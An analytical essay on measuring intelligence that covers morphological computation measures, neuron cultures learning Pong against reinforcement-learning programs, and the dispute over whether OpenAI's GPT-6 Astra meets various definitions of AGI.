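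Low energy use could still be evidence of physical intelligence in Sitti's sense. His methods for building physical intelligence include light, strong composites and surface fibres that reduce air drag, both of which save energy. By his definition, good mechanics can be a form of intelligence, so whether the Cornell robot has intelligence or just good mechanics is partly a question about words. It also depends on what the robot can do, which can't be judged from its energy use on flat ground. Asimo, for example, can finish a course with a staircase that would stop the cart.

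In *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?*, Winfield (2017) gives each animal or robot four scores instead of one. They cover the intelligence its body provides, swarm behaviour, individual intelligence (what it does and learns on its own), and what it learns from others. A Mars rover scores high for its body because its wheel mountings flex over rocks without explicit control. A driverless car has a simple body but scores high for individual intelligence. None of his example robots scores on more than two of the four measures, while the animals he compares with people score on three.

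Winfield admits that all these values are crude guesses, and asks whether a crocodile really has half the individual intelligence of a human. He suggests counting the actions an agent can choose from at each moment. That would probably put Asimo ahead of the Cornell robot, whose controller only switches signals on and off. But the total depends on how one action is defined, which could be "actuate left motor" or a whole trip to the charging station.

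### What the body does without the controller

Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, proposed measuring information instead of energy. They divide an agent and its surroundings into a controller and a "world", which includes the agent's own body. At each step the world is in a state w, the controller sends an action a, and the world moves to its next state, w′. Their measure is how much w helps to predict w′ for someone who already knows a:

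Σ p(w, a, w′) × log₂ [ p(w′ | w, a) / p(w′ | a) ], added up over every combination of w, a and w′

Here p(w, a, w′) is how often the combination occurs. The fraction compares the probability of the next state given both the last state and the action with its probability given the action alone.

The smallest possible world holds one bit, so its state w is either 0 or 1. Suppose both states are equally common and the controller chooses its action a, also 0 or 1, by tossing a coin. If the next state always copies the current one, it can be predicted with certainty from w and a, but only with probability ½ from a alone. The logarithm is then log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 in every case, so the measure is 1 bit. If the next state copies the action instead, it can be predicted with certainty from a alone. Both probabilities are then 1, so the logarithm and the measure are 0.

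Zahedi and Ay divide the scores by the logarithm of the number of states so that they range from 0 to 1. Their second measure is 1 minus the amount that knowing the action improves predictions of the next state when the last state is already known. In the one-bit world, the two measures agree in the simple cases and disagree in others.

| How the next state arises | Effect of the world | 1 minus effect of the action |
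|---|---|---|
| It copies the last state | 1 | 1 |
| It copies an independent action | 0 | 0 |
| It is a coin toss | 0 | 1 |
| It copies the last state if the action matches, and is otherwise a coin toss | 0.31 | 0.69 |

A rock can score well on both measures. The second measure always gives it 1, because no action changes its state. The first also gives it 1 if the rock is observed equally often on each of two sides and stays on that side each time. If it always lies on the same side, the first measure gives it 0, because there is nothing to predict. Zahedi and Ay say that neither measure captures the quality or complexity of behaviour. When they began using the measures to train a six-legged walking machine, they multiplied the score by the distance the machine travelled. A rock would score 0 under that rule because it doesn't move.

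The measures also fail to separate body from controller when the action depends entirely on the last state. Knowing the action then reveals the state, so the first measure is 0 and the second is 1, whatever the body is like. Braitenberg's light-seeking vehicle, whose two sensors are wired straight to its two motors, gets these scores. Zahedi and Ay think either score could be right, because the body contributes little if the wires count as a controller and everything if they count as part of the body. Brock raised the same difficulty about drawing a line between brain and body.

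Zahedi and Ay used a simulated pendulum to test versions of the measures that use only sensor readings. A controller had to keep the pendulum turning at one revolution per second. When the controller acted only on large errors, it stopped pushing after about two seconds, and the first measure gave 0.54. When it corrected the speed 100 times a second, the score was 0.01. When they kept the constant corrections but added strong noise to the sensor, the score rose to 0.46. They expected this, because the pendulum's inertia smooths out the erratic pushes. A worse sensor can therefore raise the score even if the body stays the same.

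To apply the measure to two real robots, an observer would have to decide how finely to divide each robot's states and how long each time step lasts. The duration matters because even a tightly controlled limb hardly moves in a thousandth of a second, so its next state is nearly the same as its last. Both robots would also have to walk on the same floor, because the floor is part of the "world". Zahedi and Ay describe Asimo as showing no morphological computation, because it controls every part of its body throughout each step, but they did not calculate a score for it or for a passive walker.

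A high score isn't obviously desirable either. Zahedi and Ay point out that raising their second measure lowers "empowerment", the most influence an agent's actions could have on what happens next (a rock has none). Someone who associates intelligence with control over the future would therefore rank systems in roughly the opposite order.

### Neurons connected to Pong

The third approach gives very different systems the same game. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* used layers of about 800,000 mouse brain cells, or about a million cells grown from human stem cells, on chips covered in electrodes. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, with the choice of electrode giving its height and the pulse rate, between 4 and 40 per second, giving its horizontal position. Software compared the cells' activity in two sets of "motor" regions and moved the paddle up or down accordingly.

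After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same regular pulses for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received random pulses for four seconds. The researchers based this feedback on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to keep their sensations predictable. If the theory is right, the cells should change their activity in ways that avoid misses.

Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the researchers compared the first five minutes with the rest. The table lists what controlled the paddle in each of the 399 sessions.

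| Control of the paddle | Sessions | Separate cultures, chips or runs | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures | Yes |
| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures | Yes |
| Chip with culture fluid and no cells | 80 | 6 chips | No |
| Neurons that received no signals | 42 | 20 cultures | No |
| Random noise from a computer | 38 | 3 random seeds | No |

The t values for the improvement were 6.15 for mouse cells and 10.44 for human cells. A t value grows with both the number of sessions and the size of the change. Dividing by the square root of the number of sessions gives improvements of roughly 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium and large. This calculation treats every session as independent, but 138 sessions came from only 11 human cultures. Sessions with the same culture probably resemble one another, so the evidence is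 weaker than the t values suggest.

In the first five minutes, the human cultures did worse than chips without cells, so part of their improvement was a recovery from a poor start. By the later period, both kinds of neuron had longer average rallies than every control group. Results on the other measures were less clear. For example, human cultures had more rallies of over three hits than the random-noise control, but not significantly more than the chips without cells.

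A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Cultures improved over time only when they received regular pulses after hits and random pulses after misses. Cultures that received a silent pause after each miss performed better late in the session than those that received no feedback, but they did not improve significantly over time. Performance did not reliably carry over from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to relearn the task in every session.

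The cells changed in a way that depended on feedback and helped them hit the ball, but it is less clear whether they were playing Pong. According to Scientific American, the cells responded to electrical signals, and the researchers converted those signals and the responses into a picture of the game. Another programmer could have drawn the same signals as a boat steering towards a buoy. The picture of Pong makes the task look more familiar than it was, though this doesn't undermine the evidence of learning. In a comment for the Science Media Centre, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the results interesting and important but described them as simple circuit responses.

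### Seventy rallies each

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compares cultures of human and mouse cells with three reinforcement-learning programs, DQN, A2C and PPO, which adjust an artificial neural network according to the rewards it earns. The cultures played about 69 rallies per session on average, so the researchers gave each program 70. They ran each program from 150 random starting points and compared the results with 174 sessions of human cells and 110 of mouse cells.

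After the first five minutes, or the equivalent share of the 70 rallies, both kinds of culture averaged more hits per rally than all three programs. Only the cultures improved significantly on this measure. The result was the same whether the programs received a picture of 40 by 40 pixels, numbers describing the ball and paddle, or only the ball's position. When the picture-based programs played for tens of thousands of rallies, all three overtook the cultures.

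The programs may have had worse information than the cultures, despite the attempt to match it. In the version with numbers for both ball and paddle, the programs received the change in each position since the last frame, not the positions themselves. In the ball-only version, they did not receive the paddle's position. Neither version directly showed whether the ball was above or below the paddle. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe the cultures' input as information about the ball's position relative to the paddle. If the cultures did receive that information, they had a large advantage unrelated to how fast neurons learn.

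The result also depends on which programs the cultures were compared with. Khajehnejad and colleagues mention faster-learning methods that they left out of the main comparison, and they found that a program based on active inference, a theory related to the free energy principle, learned faster than the standard programs. The cultures therefore beat three particular programs, each limited to 70 rallies. Brett Kagan, who led the Pong experiment, made a much broader claim to the news agency AFP. He said that machines can't learn very quickly and need thousands of samples, whereas a dog can learn a trick in two or three tries (Medical Xpress, 2022).

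A dog's learning is poor evidence of how a dish of cells learns, because the cells need dozens of rallies to improve slightly and start again the next day. The claim about machines is also out of date as a generalization. On most levels of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra with its memory intact learned an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than the median successful human tester. The model had a head start from its training, but the dog also has one from evolution.

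### A search for settings that work

The newest comparison is from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) connected cultures to a simulated agent that looks for food on a 6-by-6 grid. A signal indicates whether the smell of food is strongest ahead, to the left, or to the right or behind. The agent can go forward, turn left or turn right.

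The researchers tried 1,296 combinations of pulse rate, strength and timing over about 4,000 hours, using 26 cultures. They kept 64 for further tests and ended with 12 that produced consistent learning. In those tests, the best cultures scored 1.18 times as high as a tuned DQN program in a single run of 150 steps, and 1.25 times as high in five runs of 30 steps with two-minute rests. They scored 3.6 and 5.6 times as high as a control that replayed the cells' spontaneous activity.

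The software that translated signals to and from the cells did not change during a trial, so the learning had to come from the cells. Chips without cells did not improve, nor did a control that scrambled the link between regions and actions. With the worst settings, the cells' responses fitted the task less well over successive runs. The better cultures improved only from the third run onward. Zhou and colleagues avoid calling this improvement memory because they have not yet defined the term for their system.

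They left out rule-based programs and programs that learn a simple table, on the grounds that such methods can't capture the complex learning of biological and artificial networks. This makes sense for a study of how networks learn, but those programs would be hard to beat at the task. With three signals and three actions, a table needs only nine entries. A programmer could also write a rule that goes forward when the smell is ahead and otherwise turns towards it, which should find the food on the first attempt without any learning. If the question is which system does the task best, the cultures have not yet been tested against the strongest competitors.

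Researchers from Cortical Labs took part in all of these experiments with cultures, and the newest one used the company's CL1 machines, so results from other laboratories would be especially useful. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, that studies goal-directed behaviour in organoids with a similar loop of signals and feedback.

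### The dispute over "sentience" and "intelligence"

The title of the Pong paper says that the neurons "exhibit sentience". In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty researchers wrote that the negative reaction among scientists was legitimate and challenged the central claim that a single layer of cells had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". The press release, Science in Public's *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, was worded more cautiously than the paper. In it, Kagan said that the cells' activity led to "something that resembles intelligence".

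The paper defines sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, the team replied that it had chosen the word to be "deflationary", in line with a literature that gives words such as "surprise" and "belief" exact mathematical meanings. The team denied trying to create a media buzz and said it had briefed science reporters carefully. It accepted that the paper had omitted some earlier work, and proposed glossaries in the short term and an agreed vocabulary in the longer term. Kagan and colleagues published their call for a shared vocabulary in 2024.

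The paper defined sentience, which many papers do not, but its definition is so broad that it also seems to cover the programs in the later comparison. DQN, for example, receives signals about a ball, responds to them and adapts internally. If DQN is also sentient, then calling the neurons sentient does not distinguish them from the program.

The reply also says that the paper's use of "intelligence" agrees with many of the 71 definitions that Legg and Hutter collected. That is a weak defence, because most uses of the word will agree with some definitions in so large a collection. For "sentience", the reply cites other researchers, Pereira, Garcia and Muotri (2023), who found the team's formal definitions useful. But *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns*, their paper, defines sentience as the capacity to perceive stimuli and to form a feeling that guides the response,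 and the Pong experiment did not test for feelings.

"Sentience" also has legal and moral consequences that "learning" does not. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre (2022) cites Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act, which protects vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and their relatives to prevent suffering. The post also says there is no reason to believe the cells enjoyed playing. The title could have said that the neurons learned from feedback without diminishing the experiment.

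### What can be held equal

**The task** can have the same rules for two systems but give them different inputs. A culture gets pulses and a program gets numbers, so researchers should at least check that both contain the same information. The choice of task also affects which system wins. The Cornell robot uses less energy than Asimo on level ground, but of the two, only Asimo has been shown to climb stairs.

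**Samples** are easy to count once everyone agrees on what a sample is. The cultures beat the three programs when each had 70 rallies, but the programs win when they get tens of thousands. Nobody has shown how a culture would perform with that many. A culture plays about 70 rallies every 20 minutes, so reaching 20,000 would take about four days of continuous play.

**Time** favours the programs, because a simulated game can run as fast as the processor allows. A computer that simulated 20 rallies a second would play 24,000 during one culture's session, which might be enough to overtake the culture. Counting preparation time would widen the gap, since the human cells had to grow for about 80 days first.

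**Energy** use depends on which parts of the system are counted. Khajehnejad and colleagues say that biological systems use far less power than computers, but their experiment did not measure it. A human brain uses about 20 watts for 86 billion neurons. At the same rate, 800,000 neurons would use about 0.2 milliwatts, or roughly 0.2 joules in a 20-minute session. A 15-watt processor uses that much in about 15 milliseconds, so the cells use far less energy if only the cells and the processor are counted. But the cells also need a computer to run the game and read 1,024 electrodes 20,000 times a second, as well as equipment to keep them alive. If that computer also draws 15 watts, it uses 18,000 joules per session. A program that learned the game on the same machine in less than 20 minutes would then use less energy than the culture and its equipment.

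**Designers' effort** is the hardest to equalise, because papers seldom record all of it. Khajehnejad and colleagues suggest that cultures arguably don't need the fine-tuning that learning programs do. But the original Pong team used three rounds of pilot studies to improve the signals, and the later search took 4,000 hours, as long as 12,000 Pong sessions. Picking the best of many settings also favours lucky results, although Zhou and colleagues reduced that problem by retesting the chosen settings on different cultures. A fairer comparison would let each side try the same number of settings beforehand, and would count as effort the few minutes it takes to write the rule for following a smell.

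## Judging an announcement of general intelligence

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, found no definition, test or standard of evidence in either statement.

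Brockman hedged more than the headlines suggested. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Thompson had interviewed him before the launch, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026). According to Bu's Chinese summary of that interview, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*, Brockman expected either the previous model, Astra itself or the next model to cross most people's threshold for AGI. He was firmer about his own view, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there."

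Huang did not hedge, but TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had already announced AGI earlier in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents. Unless he changed what he meant by AGI between the two announcements, Astra can't be what achieved it.

Both companies gain from the announcement. The Australian magazine Information Age reports that OpenAI, valued at more than $852 billion, is preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with 400,000 more to come, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). None of this makes the claim false, but neither man gave a definition, so whether it is true depends on the definition readers choose.

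### A name without a test

The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a book that a group of researchers began planning in 2001. By then people used "artificial intelligence" for chess programs and spam filters, and the group wanted a title that described the field's original ambition. They rejected "Real AI" and were unhappy with "Synthetic Intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished his master's degree, suggested "artificial general intelligence". A few years later the group learned that a physicist, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in 1997 without anybody noticing. When the group chose the name, they had not agreed how anyone would recognise the intelligence they hoped to build.

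The AGI Society says there is still no generally accepted test of general intelligence, so its comparison sets Astra's published results beside tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. The table begins with Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers cannot explain. For both, the evidence comes from earlier GPT models. In 2025, for example, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that when GPT-4.5 was told to play a persona, interrogators took it for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations. That is well above the rate Turing predicted, so anyone who accepts his game as the threshold should date AGI to before Astra.

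### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as an autonomous system that does better than people at "most economically valuable work". "Most" presumably means more than half, but the charter doesn't specify whether to count jobs, hours or wages. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable also depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. A fall in the price of translation could move a system closer to or further from AGI even if the system didn't change.

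OpenAI did publish results on professional work. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, up from 18.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer that gives partial credit. These are large gains, but the charter's criterion is whether a system outperforms people, and the published tables include no human scores. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark does make that comparison, by having experts judge a model's work against that of professionals in 44 occupations. EconoTimes notes in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, so it is still unclear whether the model meets the company's own definition.

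The other evidence on work is less favourable. Huxiu reports that Astra, working alone, has a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of about 12 hours, but reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of about 70 minutes. Employers usually want better than 80 per cent. Epoch AI's tests of its own office work, described earlier, also make it harder to assume that Astra would pass.

Under OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not cover a system that qualified. Press reports in 2024 said the two companies had adopted a different definition from the one in OpenAI's charter, defining AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also generate billions without being generally intelligent. The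 profit threshold could be checked against company accounts, but it measured sales as much as ability.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They have since replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed term, according to Huxiu. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was referring to this change when he said that the word "AGI" no longer had contractual force. A few years earlier, a declaration from OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access to the technology, so Microsoft would have had strong reason to contest it. When Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era in September 2026, his statement did not trigger a review.

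### As good as a skilled adult

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Legg co-wrote in 2023, separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. For general systems, the levels are:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at least as good as the top 10 per cent of skilled adults
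- Virtuoso: at least as good as the top 1 per cent
- Superhuman: better than everyone

The range covers non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that DeepMind placed the leading language models of the time at the Emerging level and considered the Competent level closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

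Astra is certainly better than those models, but its published scores can't be converted into a level. The 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench is the share of the test that Astra got right, whereas the levels are based on rank among people. Astra would be Competent at those tasks if the median skilled adult scored 30 per cent, but not if that person scored 80 per cent. ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, has a human baseline, which Astra beat on nearly every game level once OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning. But that baseline comes from members of the public who had finished the level, and the games are a small part of the range of tasks. Astra's level under this definition can't be determined until somebody tests Astra and skilled adults on the same broad set of tasks.

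### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They adapted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities into ten areas worth 10 points each, so a score of 100 per cent means AGI. They split each area's points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. Graders work from task descriptions with examples and use the best tests available at the time, because a fixed set of questions can leak into a model's training.

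| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, shortly before Astra's release, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for these two models. Astra would probably gain points in several areas. The adaptation item, for example, tests whether a system can infer hidden rules from feedback, as in a card-sorting test where the examiner says only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 scored zero on this item, while Astra worked out the rules of whole games from less information than such a test provides.

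Long-term memory storage, the area where earlier models scored zero, is harder to judge. It requires a system to learn something new and still have it later. One sample question is "Can you remind me what our grocery list is?" In its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI gave Astra an experimental way to keep notes when a session grows too long for the model to hold at once, and to search earlier parts of that session. A model with such notes could produce the grocery list if somebody had mentioned it earlier in the session. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a missing ability. Their example is a model that uses a huge working memory in place of long-term storage. They suggest that a real memory system might continually adjust the model's own parameters.

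If searchable notes count, Astra may have some of these 10 points. If they don't, and its parameters stay fixed, it cannot score above 90 even with full marks in everything else. So two graders could watch the same model recall the same list and disagree about whether it can be AGI, because one judges the behaviour and the other the mechanism. Huxiu notes that Astra invented a compact notation for keeping track of the games, but discarded it afterwards and couldn't build on it in later tasks.

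The total can also mislead people about how close a model is to the threshold for general intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten areas, since strong ones can hide weak ones. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root gives a kind of average that is lower when the scores are uneven. GPT-5 then drops from 57 per cent to 0 because it scored zero in one area. Under both methods, a model needs full marks in every area to reach the threshold of 100 per cent, but the two totals give very different impressions of the distance left. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a model with 90 per cent and no long-term storage would have a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing all ten scores.

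### An artificial scientist

Michael Timothy Bennett, who also wrote *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, treats intelligence as adaptation and defines AGI as an artificial scientist. A scientist has to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it, get that evidence and change approach when the evidence doesn't match expectations. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't specify how well a system must do these things to count as AGI.

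OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. Within days of the AGI statements, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society cautions against giving Astra full credit for the solution, because a more capable internal model found the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. Even if OpenAI's systems can together do what a scientist does, Astra, the one on sale, might not be able to do so alone.

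The evidence does not extend to experimental work. In the pilot study described earlier, Astra mistook a side effect of its own settings for a key finding, which is the kind of mistake a scientist needs to catch. The definition must also require some breadth. The AGI Society's list includes the Robot Scientist, a laboratory machine that was forming and testing hypotheses about yeast genes by 2009, and nobody thought it was generally intelligent.

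Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI companies, prefers to judge generality by a list of tasks. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, named ten varied tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include mastering almost any new video game within hours, turning written proofs into a form that a computer can check, writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. Astra's results are directly relevant to the video game and proof tasks, but much less relevant to writing the book or making the discovery.

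### Whether AGI needs a body

The table shows whether Astra meets each definition and whether that definition requires a system to have a body. "Untested" means that the published results are not enough to tell.

| Definition or test | Threshold | Astra | Body needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's game | Interrogators often mistake it for a person | Yes, judging by earlier GPT models | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Untested; evidence leans towards no | Depends how much valuable work is physical |
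| Reported Microsoft terms | Able to generate $100 billion in profit | Not shown | No |
| DeepMind's Competent level | Median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks | Untested | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 per cent across ten abilities | Untested; no, if notes don't count as memory | No |
| Bennett | An artificial scientist | Partly shown in mathematics | For laboratory science |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Partial evidence | No |
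| ARC Prize | Acquires any skill a person can, as efficiently | Yes in its games; otherwise untested | Yes, if taken literally |
| Coffee test | Makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Untested; impossible without a robot | Yes |

People used to assume that an intelligent machine would have a body. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. The coffee test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar home and make a pot of coffee. Astra could explain the steps but cannot carry them out on its own. It therefore fails both this test and Pfeifer and Bongard's standard that only physical systems can be intelligent, regardless of its reported results.

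Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors". They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. Somebody who expects AGI to replace plumbers is therefore thinking of what they call Replacement AI.

OpenAI's charter falls in between, and whether a program without a body can meet its definition depends on how much work is done at a desk. If desk work makes up 60 per cent of all economically valuable work, the program would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of desk work to reach "most". If desk work makes up only 45 per cent, no such program can qualify, even if it does all of it perfectly. A company could connect the model to robots, but then the claim would be about the combined system, and the robots'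 failures would count too.

ARC Prize's definition has a similar problem. It covers "any skill a human can" acquire, which includes swimming and plastering a wall, but its tests consist of games on a screen. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

### What rival and later models change

If Astra was the first AGI, it should have passed some test that earlier models failed. A general lead over its rivals can't serve as that test, because in OpenAI's own table Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge (65.0 against 57.2 per cent), and on a combined index from the firm Artificial Analysis (65.7 against 61.2). ARC-AGI-3 is a better candidate, since the best rival score in the table is 30.2 per cent. But using it would make learning new games the threshold for AGI, and the organisation that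 built the games rejects that reading.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still failed some of the simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. Nobody gave the questions to eight-year-olds, but Walsh was probably right.

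Even Claude Fable 5.2, which averaged 82 per cent on Epoch's office tasks, did not reach the employee standard on any of them. This is a reason to doubt that the charter's threshold had been passed in September, at least for unsupervised work. But some scores are now near the employee standard, which is a reason to expect the answer to change.

### Who disagrees about what

The two sides agree about Astra more than their slogans suggest. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. But Marcus also called Astra "pretty impressive" and wrote that several reports suggest a genuine advance, according to the Physics Forums user gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*. ARC Prize doesn't call the model AGI but describes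 it as a step change.

Walsh's prediction is a factual claim, because a test can show that it is wrong. Whether Astra beats professionals at their own jobs is also a factual question. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach, who both spoke to Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, disagree mostly about what "AGI" means.

Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig argued that those models could already do tasks they were not directly trained for. To predict the next word of any text, a model has to learn a great deal about the world, so he suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. The early models did many things badly, but he sees this as a lack of skill rather than of generality. One objection is that people with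 brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or compose music. He replies that language models do not separate language from other abilities so cleanly.

Bach, an early AGI researcher, says a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn and reason better. Both men can accept every published figure about Astra, including the number of processors it took to train. They disagree about whether "general intelligence" includes efficient learning, as Bach and Chollet hold, and another benchmark result wouldn't settle their disagreement.

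Aguilera Briones found the same pattern with evidence from 2024 and 2025. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on DeepMind's levels, psychological testing or efficient learning. Economic definitions couldn't be applied without data on whether AI was replacing workers. He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, and the evidence predates Astra, but the September dispute has followed much the same pattern.

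Huxiu draws a different conclusion from the disagreement, arguing that if a model had really crossed the threshold, people would have stopped arguing. I doubt this, because people who use a word differently can argue indefinitely about a system they understand perfectly.

### The charge of moving the threshold

Forrester, a consultancy, says that AGI has arrived and that independent critics keep changing the criteria. Its main example is Marcus, who helped write the Hendrycks definition but answered Huang with the ten tasks. Forrester thinks several of those tasks describe superintelligence, and it has a point about the Nobel and the Pulitzer, which hardly any well-educated adult could win. But Marcus and Brundage published their list at the end of 2024, before the Hendrycks definition and well before Astra. Marcus may have picked the harder standard, but he didn't invent it in response to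 Astra's result. Astra hadn't passed the easier standard either, because nobody had yet applied it to Astra.

The charge describes much of the field's history. Musser writes that with each advance, from chess programs to chatbots, researchers used to redefine intelligence to exclude machines. Sometimes they had a good reason. Many people had assumed that a machine would need broad intelligence to play great chess, but Deep Blue showed that it needed only fast search and a good way to score positions. It made sense to drop the test because it didn't measure what people had thought. The charge is fairer when a critic sets a threshold and, after a system passes it, asks for something else without explaining what the first test missed.

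ARC Prize handled this well. It had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from AI, and it acknowledged that Astra had proved this wrong. It could still decline to call the model AGI without changing its criteria, because it had announced beforehand that a perfect score wouldn't be enough.

Thresholds can also move down. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must outperform people at most valuable work, but the company's president now talks of AGI as a spiritual concept. Agüera y Arcas complains that the threshold has moved up, because many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence or want to know whether the machine is conscious. The AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". He uses Astra and finds that he could do everything it does, though more slowly, and that it lacks a creative spark. By the DeepMind levels, a system that matched a capable person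 at everything he does would more than qualify, so Goertzel's doubt about Astra must rest on the missing spark or on the small number of people whose work he has compared with it.

### Whether any intelligence is general

The AI researcher Yann LeCun rejects the question, because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised and only seems general to us. The "no free lunch" theorem gives this kind of scepticism a mathematical basis. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a string of three 0s and 1s and has to predict the last. Any rule it follows will be right for exactly four of the eight possible strings, because each opening can be followed by either 0 or 1. No rule beats any other unless some strings turn up more often. Similarly, no learner is better than the rest across all possible problems, and one that does well in our world does so because it suits our world.

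In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun responded that this ignores efficiency. He also said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, since he objects to using "general" to mean "human-level".

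I think LeCun is right about the vocabulary. The theorem counts all problems equally, including those where the past is no help in predicting the future. It doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simple environments more weight. People who say that AGI has arrived don't mean that Astra can predict random digits. If they replaced "general" with "about as broad as a person", LeCun's objection would no longer apply, but we'd still have to find out whether Astra is that broad.

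### Whether to drop the term

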